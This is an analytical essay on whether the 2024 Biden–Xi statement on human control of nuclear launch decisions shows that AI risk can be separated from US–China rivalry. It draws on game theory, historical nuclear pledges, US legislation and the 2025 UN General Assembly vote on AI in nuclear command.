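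A narrower idea is to define the forbidden systems by what they do. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) discuss weapons in general and consider labels such as "human in the loop" too vague for regulation. They would give extra scrutiny to any system that depends on modern AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. Applied to nuclear weapons, this rule would cover most of what the Lima sentence leaves out, but governments would themselves still have to examine the systems it identified.

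Su and colleagues also suggest national declarations on the use of AI in nuclear forces, hotlines for incidents that involve AI, and rules of conduct like those American and Soviet ships followed during the Cold War. Their easiest proposal to verify is a ban on nuclear weapons carried by autonomous vehicles, because the vehicles can be photographed. One example is the Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is reportedly developing. But many drones could carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Su and colleagues think the ban might have to cover all of those too. That would mean asking both militaries to give up weapons they are building.

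## Whether a nearly costless promise shows that AI risk can be separated from rivalry

Washington gave up almost nothing in the Lima statement, and Beijing gave up only an option it had no known plan to use. Some take the statement as evidence of separability, the claim that two rivals can agree on AI risks and keep the agreement while their wider rivalry continues. Others think it shows only that governments will renounce what they never wanted. Both sides mostly accept the same facts about Lima, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn from such an easy promise.

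### The two readings

Sullivan took a hopeful view in a 2026 interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, calling the statement "a breaking of the seal" because the two governments had discovered they could do something together on AI. Officials who want another such statement can cite the one both presidents approved when colleagues insist that the other side will never agree. According to two industry sources in the same article, people in the AI industry have advised the Trump administration to seek targeted deals on specific risks, like the one in Lima, rather than a single sweeping agreement.

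Researchers have also built on the statement. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) counts it among the signs of a "demonstrated potential for bilateral engagement". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches what it calls a hypothetical path to a treaty. In the first stage, both countries promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. The proposal presents this promise as building on the 2024 statement, but it would be a very large step beyond it, because a military might really want to attack a power grid. At the same meeting in Lima, Biden complained to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.

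Some of this optimism rests on a bigger promise than the leaders made. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that they agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, finds a "growing international consensus" that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, and cites Lima as evidence. The Lima sentence mentions neither execution nor the rest of the command system. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on the American promise, says in ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI* that people who misstate it as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) are profoundly wrong. He wants AI throughout the American system, apart from the decision to use the weapons. If both countries had agreed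 to keep AI out of nuclear command, they would have given up something they want, and the case that AI risk can be separated from rivalry would be far stronger.

The best argument that AI risk can be separated from rivalry is that many AI risks may resemble AI control of nuclear launches, in that neither government wants the bad outcome and each would feel safer knowing that the other is guarding against it. For example, neither benefits from a model that gives bad advice to power station operators. If there are many such risks, an agreement on one of them that required little sacrifice is a fair sample of what further agreements would be like, and critics are wrong to ask for painful sacrifices. China's willingness to make a statement at all is also of some significance. McGuire, who is no dove on China, notes that Beijing is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

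The skeptics reply that negotiators picked the subject because it was easy. A year before Lima, Joe Wang had told Breaking Defense that the two countries' interests could align on nuclear weapons but that conventional weapons were "where it gets a little murkier". McGuire's own account supports the skeptics. He remembers that when he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States should renounce AI for nuclear launch decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. They had no such programme to defend and had never thought of having one.

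MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the skeptical point most precisely in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, though they favour more talks. They write that neither country's decision to keep humans in control depended on the other's doing the same, and that the two governments negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". If that is right, the Lima affirmation is little evidence about uses of AI that give their owner power, such as finding submarines or breaking into networks, because there each government's restraint would depend very much on the other's.

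Sullivan's position shows how different the two kinds of question can be. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), officials in the outgoing Biden administration said privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. The same article reports that Sullivan urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for the technology. He may have been right on both counts. But nobody in Lima had to choose between staying ahead in AI and keeping the promise, so the meeting did not show which would take priority.

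Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) takes a middle position. It calls autonomous launch by a machine "relatively easy to disavow", yet suggests there may be more room for agreement on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. That would make the Lima affirmation a sensible first step, but a poor guide to how negotiations on those other issues would go.

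### What cheap talk can convey

Economists call talk cheap when it does not directly change anybody's gains or losses. Cheap talk can still carry information, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* with Sally, a job applicant who alone knows how able she is. Suppose she would be bored in an easy job if her ability is high and overwhelmed in a hard job if it is low. She then has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing.

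*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes. One player knows something and sends a message to another, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender can still be believed, but only if the message is vague.

A small version of their model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that human control over a country's launch system is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), that all scores are equally likely, and that only the country's own government knows its score. A rival estimates the score from a message sent by that government, which wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the true score. The government can't credibly report an exact score, because a government at 0.5 would say 0.6, the rival would learn to subtract 0.1, and the government would then say 0.7.

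Two vague messages do work, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The rival takes the first to mean 0.15 on average and the second to mean 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 wants the rival to believe 0.4, halfway between those two estimates, so it does not care which message it sends. Governments with lower scores prefer to send "below 0.3" and those with higher scores prefer "above 0.3", so they all tell the truth. But once the government wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, every government sends the flattering message and the rival learns nothing.

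Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, calls this last outcome babbling, and notes that a listener can always ignore cheap talk, even when the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin think this is too pessimistic a description of how people behave. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

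The Lima statement is weak evidence that either government keeps humans in control of nuclear launches. A government that does so would want its rival to know, but one with a secret automatic launcher would also want its rival to believe that humans were in control, since discovering the launcher would alarm the rival and might lead it to build one too. The statement bears even less directly on whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry. A government that would keep an AI agreement when doing so harmed its interests and one that would drop it at the first quarrel over Taiwan could both have made the statement sincerely.

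### Costly signals

A government can make itself more believable by doing something it would be unwilling to do if it were bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or he can tie his hands by making a commitment so publicly that audiences at home will punish him if he goes back on it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

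Biden and Xi gave up nothing by making the promise in Lima. They may have constrained their governments very slightly, because a government that later announced an automatic launch system would have to explain the change. But hardly anyone in either country was watching for such a change. Biden was about to leave office, so any embarrassment would fall on a successor who had promised nothing, and Xi does not face voters.

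An American law would bind a president more tightly than the affirmation does. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu were promoting a bill, backed by four Republican representatives, to keep a human in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. On the day of the Woodside summit, Markey said that nothing Xi told Biden was binding and that new laws were needed whatever the two men agreed. Guerra (2024), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, recommends the bill as a way to build confidence with China, since Congress would refuse to fund fully autonomous launch systems. The law would give Beijing a firmer assurance than a readout, but it would forbid what the Pentagon had already promised not to do. Beijing would therefore learn more about how durable American policy is than about whether Washington is willing to give anything up.

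In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair: instalment costs, which a government commits itself to paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays early but can recover later if it follows through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where a large sacrifice is unlikely. The two governments could, for instance, pay in advance to staff and equip a joint office for handling AI accidents, which would be worth the money only if both kept using it.

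### How far the statement should move anyone's belief

The following hypothetical numbers illustrate how a promise that requires little sacrifice differs, as evidence, from one that requires a lot.

Suppose that before Lima an observer thinks there is a 0.30 chance that AI risk is separable from the rivalry. If it is, the two presidents would very probably make a statement like the one in Lima, say with probability 0.9. If it isn't, they might well make it anyway, since it costs them so little, say with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

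(0.30 × 0.9) ÷ (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.36.

The observer's estimate has risen from 30 per cent to about 36. That is somewhat more hopeful, but it would not justify much change in policy.

Suppose instead that one side gives up something useful, such as a military AI system, and lets the other side check. This would be less likely than a statement even if the risks are separable, so suppose its probability is 0.4 in that case and only 0.04 if they aren't. The same formula then gives a probability of 0.12 ÷ 0.148, or about 0.81, that the risks are separable. Giving up the system is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely if the risks are separable as if they aren't, while the statement is only about 1.3 times as likely.

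The result of the first calculation depends mostly on the figure of 0.7, which is open to challenge. China declined to make the promise for about a year, which suggests that rivals do not always make such promises just because they are easy to make. An observer who therefore lowers the figure to 0.4 arrives at 0.49 instead of 0.36. Whether that is reasonable depends on why Beijing held back. If it distrusted Washington, then the two governments overcame an obstacle that the rivalry itself had created, as a believer in separability would predict. If Beijing was only holding out for better terms or a more convenient date, its delay gives much less reason to lower the figure.

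The absence of a costly act after the statement is also evidence. Its probability is 0.6 if AI risk can be separated from rivalry and 0.96 if it can't, so observers who wait and see no such act should lower their belief in separability from 0.36 to about 0.26, which is below its level before the presidents met. Optimists would be right to object that a few months is too short a wait, but the statement becomes weaker evidence of separability the longer no costly act follows it.

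### When trust decides what a government does

The discussion so far has treated the statement as evidence for outsiders. The statement might also change what the two governments do, if each would automate launch decisions only because it feared the other was about to.

A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how this could work. Each government either keeps humans in control of launches or automates them. The first number in each cell is what the government choosing the row gets, and the second is what its rival gets.

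| | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans in control** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Automate** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each government gets its best payoff, 4, if both keep humans in control. A government that does so alone gets 0, perhaps because it fears losing its missiles before anyone can give the order. A government that automates gets 3 if its rival keeps humans in control and 2 if its rival also automates. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival's keeping humans in control. It then expects 4*p* if it does the same, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it automates. Keeping humans in control is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, so a government will automate if it puts *p* at 60 per cent but not at 70 per cent. The Lima statement could therefore matter a great deal if it raised *p* above that threshold, even though it required neither government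 to give anything up.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this kind of hope in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A government that has already decided to automate gets 3 if its rival keeps humans in control and 2 if the rival also automates, so it too wants its rival to believe that humans will stay in control. It will therefore make the same promise as an honest government, and the promise is no evidence of what either government will do.

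In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing, because a government that expects its rival to believe it and act accordingly has good reason to keep it. But the promise is not self-signalling, because a government would also want to be believed if it were lying. Farrell and Rabin recognized that Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would help anyway.

Experimenters have since tested this, with mixed results. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, had 162 people in Barcelona, almost all of them students, play games of this type for money. In one version the level of trust required was exactly two-thirds. When nobody could send a message, both players chose the cooperative move in 21 per cent of rounds. When one player could first write down an intended move, both cooperated in 84 per cent, so most people did not follow Aumann's logic, although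 it was sound.

In other sessions, however, the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Players then cooperated only about half the time after a cooperative message, compared with 94 per cent when the message came first. The two governments in Lima were probably closer to the case where the move came first, because each had settled long before who would decide on a launch. A listener in Beijing therefore had reason to wonder whether the Americans were describing their policy accurately or only making it look better.

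Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions at the same time, which is closer to what happened in Lima. Their subjects in Manchester reached the best outcome in 18.5 per cent of rounds with announcements and 5.5 per cent without. Even after both players had announced that they would cooperate, they did so in fewer than half of their choices. Announcements also raised the share of rounds in which one player cooperated and the other did not, from 27 to 47 per cent. In the nuclear version, such a mismatch means that one government relied on the promise while the other automated launch decisions.

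The comparison may be too harsh on governments. The experimenters kept their subjects anonymous and changed their partners every round so that nobody could build a reputation or retaliate, whereas Washington and Beijing will deal with each other for decades. However, governments also have far more to lose by trusting the wrong partner than the students, who risked only a small amount of money.

In some situations no amount of talk will help. If a government that automates alone got 5 instead of 3 in the table, it would do better by automating whether its rival kept humans in control (5 against 4) or automated too (2 against 0). Even complete certainty about the rival would then give it no reason to hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Charness tested this game too, and found that senders promised to cooperate 80 per cent of the time, while both kinds of player defected 90 per cent of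 the time.

Talk becomes unnecessary under a different change to the original table, in which a government that keeps humans in control gets 3 rather than 0 when its rival automates. Human control is then the better choice whatever the rival does. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this situation, and it is probably the best guess about nuclear launches in 2024, since the United States had promised human control two years earlier without waiting for China. Both governments would then be sincere in their promise and likely to keep it, but we would learn nothing from it about how they behave when they could gain by breaking a promise.

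Whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry therefore depends largely on which of these games describes the rest of AI. Many people in Washington seem to have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, said in May 2026 that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China because they saw "a winner-takes-all race". If they are right, promises about the most advanced models will be worth as little as those of Charness's defectors. Axios, in its article on Sullivan, expected no single winner and thought that both countries would end up with very advanced AI. A government that believes this, and also fears losing control of its own systems, is playing something more like the first game, where reassurance is useful. The Lima statement does not help decide between these views.

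### Why governments keep easy promises

As far as anyone knows, both countries have kept their word since Lima. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave a reason for caution about treating such compliance as an argument for further agreements. Other scholars had observed that states comply with most of their treaties even without enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs and his colleagues replied that states might comply so well because their treaties require so little of them.

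An agreement can be measured by its depth, meaning how far it moves a state from what it would otherwise have done. Nearly every driver will obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, but that is no evidence that they would obey a limit of 50. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so these tend to need a way to punish cheating. Governments know this and tend to write shallow agreements when they cannot punish cheating. A long record of compliance may therefore show only that governments were careful about what they signed.

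The Lima statement fits this account closely. It has no enforcement, apparently perfect compliance and very little depth. China's position on autonomous weapons is similar. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that Beijing could say it supported a ban on them because it used the term only for systems that have no human oversight and can't be switched off once running. Few armies want a weapon like that, so China could comply with such a ban and still build almost any autonomous weapon it might find useful.

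Shallow agreements can still be useful. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, prefers to judge AI diplomacy between the two countries by the standard of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so lower the risk of accidental escalation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended AI talks in 2026 on roughly these grounds. The superpowers valued having a hotline even though it limited neither side's arsenal. But the Lima sentence does rather badly by this standard too, because neither side learned anything new from it about the other's command system.

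### Earlier nuclear promises that cost little

Nuclear powers have made cheap promises before. Three episodes come close to Lima, and enough time has passed to see what became of them.

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that the United States and Russia would stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other by the end of May. The Americans aimed theirs at the open ocean in case of an accidental launch. Neither side could check what the other had done, and Bruce Blair and two colleagues pointed out in 1997 that crews could restore the old targets within seconds. Despite the pledge, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile in January 1995 and activated Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

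Nobody formally cancelled the detargeting pledge. The Obama administration was still aiming American missiles at the ocean in 2010, when its nuclear policy review proposed asking Russia to reconfirm that it was doing the same. Vladimir Putin had threatened in 2007 to aim missiles at targets in Europe if the United States put missile defences there. Washington and Moscow cooperated in costly ways in the 1990s, above all by using American money to dismantle and secure Soviet weapons. But Congress had approved that programme in 1991, so the pledge can't have led to it.

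The second episode is the closest to Lima because it involved the same two countries. In Beijing in June 1998, Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised that the United States and China would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which would have required a change in American policy. Washington refused, and the two sides settled for the promise on targeting, which committed them to less.

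In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to Washington, and Beijing suspended military contacts and arms control talks. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The targeting pledge outlasted both crises, and Barack Obama and Hu Jintao reaffirmed it in 2009. In all that time the two governments added no means of checking it and no further limits on their nuclear forces. China later began the build-up that worried American officials in 2023. A promise between these two countries can evidently survive a good deal of hostility, perhaps because keeping it requires so little, but it can also last for decades without leading to stronger commitments.

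The most hopeful precedent is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint statement in Geneva in November 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Like the Lima statement, it required almost nothing of either side. Two years later they signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which their countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors. In 1991 Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed a treaty to cut long-range weapons.

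The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 failed because Gorbachev would accept no deal on missiles unless Reagan also limited his planned defences in space. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, a step towards the treaty signed that year. To separate the two issues, he sacrificed leverage in a dispute he cared about.

It is much harder to show that the Geneva sentence caused any of this. Gorbachev had new ideas about security and an economy that could not sustain its military spending, and he had unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, before he met Reagan. The sentence may have helped him argue for concessions at home, or it may equally have been an early sign of a change that would have happened anyway.

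The later history of the same words suggests the second explanation. Less than two months after the five nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. A year later he suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Putin never disowned the sentence, and his May 2024 communiqué with Xi repeated it. But the communiqué also gave tacit Chinese approval to Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, as Sheridan writes for CEPA.

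So the same sentence was followed by the deepest nuclear cuts of the Cold War after 1985 and by the collapse of nuclear arms control after 2022. Four or five cases are far too few for statistics, but someone who had read only the sentence could not have guessed what was coming either time. The leaders' other actions at the time, such as halting tests or massing troops on a border, would have been a much better guide.

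### Three tests for later events

If the statement settles so little by itself, the evidence has to come from what the two governments did afterwards. Three questions can sort that evidence, but a favourable answer means much more for some than for others.

One test of whether AI risk can be separated from rivalry is whether the promise survives disputes. If a new president repeated it in the middle of a trade war, that would be evidence for separation, particularly if he disliked his predecessor's diplomacy. It would be evidence against separation if either government withdrew the promise or refused to repeat it without a concession on something else, as Beijing did when it tied arms control talks to Taiwan in July 2024. Silence is harder to interpret, since a government may not bother to repeat what it regards as obvious. The 1998 pledge and the fate of the 1985 sentence both suggest that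 survival alone is weak evidence, because a government gives up little by leaving such a statement in place.

The promise would be stronger evidence that AI risk can be separated from rivalry if it required the two governments to change what they do. They could define human control, extend it to the warnings and advice that reach a president, or exchange information about what their software does. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* includes expert proposals for red lines around nuclear systems, human control over consequential cyberattacks, and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Of these, the rule on cyberattacks would require the most change, because both countries use such attacks. A pledge to keep all AI under human control would cover far more than the Lima statement but might still not require anyone to change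 anything.

Agreements on AI will also deepen more slowly than those on missiles did, because they are so much harder to verify. Perry World House is less worried about how fast the technology changes, since armed forces take years to adopt new systems and an agreement reached now would not be outdated in a few months.

The hardest test is whether either government will accept a disadvantage to reduce AI risk. It might delay a system that its armed forces want, admit the other side's inspectors, or report an embarrassing failure of its own before its rival finds out. Observers would have to judge each time whether the government would have done the same thing anyway. An American rule that keeps humans in charge of launches fails this test, and so would a Chinese promise to supervise AI models, which the Party already does for its own reasons.

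A government might also give up something valuable because the other side offered something in return. In 2024, Washington turned down a trade of chips for Chinese safety commitments. Had it accepted, both governments would have made a real concession, and the deal would have been the most serious AI agreement between them. But they would have reached it by bargaining over the rivalry itself, and China would have had strong reason to drop its commitments the next time Washington tightened its chip export controls.

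## 2025: a new US administration and a vote at the United Nations

In December 2024, about five weeks after he met Xi in Lima, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Section 1638, a short provision, deals with AI and nuclear weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, calls it the first American law on the subject. Biden left office four weeks later. Over the next year, the new administration let the AI talks with Beijing lapse and voted against a United Nations resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, but it repeated the American promise of human control.

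### What Congress wrote

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* has two parts. The first is an opinion, called a "sense of Congress", that AI could help to secure strategic communications and early warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve computer models of how the weapons work, but that the military must take "particular care" not to make its most critical weapons easier to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include the validation of messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

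The congressional text complements the Lima sentence, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but probably not the steps that follow. Congress assumed that the president decides and addressed those later steps, in which a person has to act, such as by turning a key, before a missile leaves. It also mentioned the checking of launch messages, which the Lima sentence leaves out. Neither text limits the use of AI to advise a president, and Congress clearly liked the idea of using AI in early warning networks.

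A ban would forbid officials to build or pay for a certain kind of system, as the bill from Senator Markey and Representative Lieu would have done by refusing money for autonomous launch. Section 1638 uses only the word "should", and it has no definition of a positive human action, no duty to report and no penalty. If the Pentagon replaced its launch crews with software, a senator could cite the section at a hearing, but it is hard to see how a court could enforce it. Encode credits Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as the measure's champions, and writes that final authorisation now remains "firmly under human control". That overstates the section's effect, because it contains the principle behind the Markey–Lieu bill without the means of enforcing it.

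Still, the section is law, so only Congress can repeal it, whereas a new president can drop the other American promises without anyone's approval. Beijing could therefore expect this policy to outlast Biden.

### The dialogue lapses

In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan recalls telling Trump's team during the transition that they "should really pick up that dialogue" on AI. He says their view of AI was "far more laissez-faire" and that they did not seem particularly interested.

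He is hardly neutral about how his successors treated his agreement, but the administration's public statements that autumn fit his description. On 27 October, American diplomats told the United Nations that their country was "committed to leading on AI" and predicted that the technology would improve international stability (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes another American statement from the same session, in which the United States warned against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare connects this with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI.

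The lapse counts more strongly against separability if rivalry caused it. Trump's officials may have dropped the dialogue because they wanted to win a race against China, or because they disliked regulating AI, in which case they might have dropped talks with a friendly country too. Both motives were probably at work. There also wasn't much of a dialogue to end, since Biden's team had never managed to hold a second round of talks after Geneva.

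Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The main result was a truce in their trade war. The next day, diplomats at the United Nations in New York voted on a text that quoted the Lima sentence.

### Mexico's resolution

Mexico's diplomats had been consulting other governments since July, and on 30 October they presented their draft to the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly. They assured the committee that the draft would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The library record of the draft, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), lists sixteen sponsors, none of which has nuclear weapons: Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and ten countries that joined later, including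 Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland.

The committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. (Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but France explained its vote on 31 October, after casting it, and NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported the result on 1 November.) The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to an analysis by Mennesson and Harjani for RSIS, a school of international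 studies in Singapore.

The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs:

- The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI in them, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons.
- It urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice, and that rule out systems which "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to tell other governments, voluntarily, what they are doing about it.
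- It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject.
- It puts the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

Despite the strong verb in the first paragraph, the resolution is not legally binding.

The resolution's demand goes much further than the Lima sentence. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision, whereas the resolution covers the whole command system, including the software that sorts warnings and the links that carry an order. The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers most of the same system, but only for "critical" actions, and it lets each government judge which actions those are, which Mexico's wording doesn't allow. The resolution doesn't keep AI out of command systems, and its wording implies that some of them will contain it. It also doesn't define control or oversight.

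The preamble quotes the Lima sentence and urges "other similar explicit declarations". It then quotes the 2022 promise but credits it only to France and Britain, although the United States made it too. Someone who knew only the resolution would think the United States had promised no more than China had.

### Promising human control and voting against it

The United States, Britain and France explained their vote in a joint statement, *Explanation of vote* (2025). They give a single reason, that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. In the next sentence, they repeat their 2022 promise of human control almost word for word.

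Trump's administration therefore renewed the American promise while voting against a demand for human control. Earlier in the same statement, the three governments complain of one nuclear-weapon state's "significant and opaque build-up", which clearly means China. The United States had kept the promise despite a change of president and a continuing quarrel with Beijing. But it was repeating the version it shares with its allies, not the one it shares with China, and doing so required no change in Pentagon practice.

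The text's limited coverage of AI's benefits is a weak reason for a no vote. Mexico had included a paragraph on what AI could contribute, though only to disarmament and its verification. The three governments presumably wanted the text to mention uses such as early warning, which Congress had praised in section 1638. But other countries made much the same complaint and voted differently. Australia wanted more about the opportunities and still voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although its delegate thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities.

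The Swiss also objected to a paragraph on AI's technical flaws, because it seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Their criticism of the drafting had some merit, since the paragraph lists automation bias as a technical limitation of AI when it is a habit of the people who use AI.

Russia's delegate told the committee that nuclear uses of AI were so sensitive that they belonged in a broader discussion of strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the draft premature, arguing that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

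That last objection is a good one, and it also applies to the Lima statement. But the resolution calls for governments to develop common understandings, and Russia voted against that too. Russia does not reject human control in principle. The Arms Control Association notes that in December 2024 Russia described human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint, but opposed using phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements.

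China also explained its abstention, and Mennesson and Harjani describe its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. A Chinese speech the day before the committee vote, about a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament, may point to a more specific reason. The delegate objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said that countries should take such measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions. Mexico's draft left reporting voluntary but urged governments to publish their policies on AI in nuclear command, which a government with this view of transparency would hardly have welcomed.

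Pakistan similarly had urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse human control but abstained, partly because it thought the resolution overlooked how much these states differ in how they run their command systems and what they disclose about them.

### Did they object to the substance or to the forum?

None of these governments defended letting a machine decide on a launch, so they may have accepted the substance and objected only to the General Assembly dealing with it. The American delegation's separate statement, the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), gives this reading some support. It does not discuss Mexico's draft, but in it the delegation denies that disarmament is suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" and blames China and Russia for failing to engage in arms control. The delegation also asks for votes on the recurring nuclear resolutions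 every two or three years instead of annually, just as Mexico was adding another item to the agenda.

Washington's reluctance extended beyond the United Nations. In early 2026, neither the United States nor China joined the declaration from a military AI summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The forum can't be the whole explanation, however. On 1 December the Assembly also adopted a more general resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, which provided for informal exchanges among governments in Geneva. The United States and Russia opposed that one as well, but Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained. They were evidently willing to let the United Nations discuss military AI, but not to accept Mexico's terms on nuclear command. At its 2024 talks with the Americans in Geneva,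 China had wanted the United Nations to lead on AI, and in October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that bodies such as the First Committee "must be strengthened, not weakened".

Trump's arrival explains part of the American record. As Klare points out, the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one a year later. It is less clear that a Democratic president would have supported the nuclear resolution, because Britain and France also opposed it, and the change of president in Washington does not explain their opposition. Biden's officials had endorsed a nuclear clause at the Seoul summit, but that clause used wording that the United States, Britain and France had chosen for themselves in 2022.

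The votes on individual paragraphs give limited evidence of why states opposed the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by a disarmament group, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the countries that requested votes on the draft. The committee voted separately on two paragraphs. The one on AI's technical flaws passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the one that keeps the subject on the agenda passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. At least one of the resolution's eight opponents therefore did not vote against the agenda paragraph, which suggests that the prospect of another debate was not every opponent's main objection. The committee held no separate vote on the demand for human control or on the paragraph that quotes Lima, either of which would have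 been a much better test of the opponents' reasons.

Mexico had also softened its draft during the consultations. Egypt voted yes but regretted how much of the original ambition had gone, and complained that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back". The revisions won over none of those powers, which suggests that their objections went beyond a few phrases.

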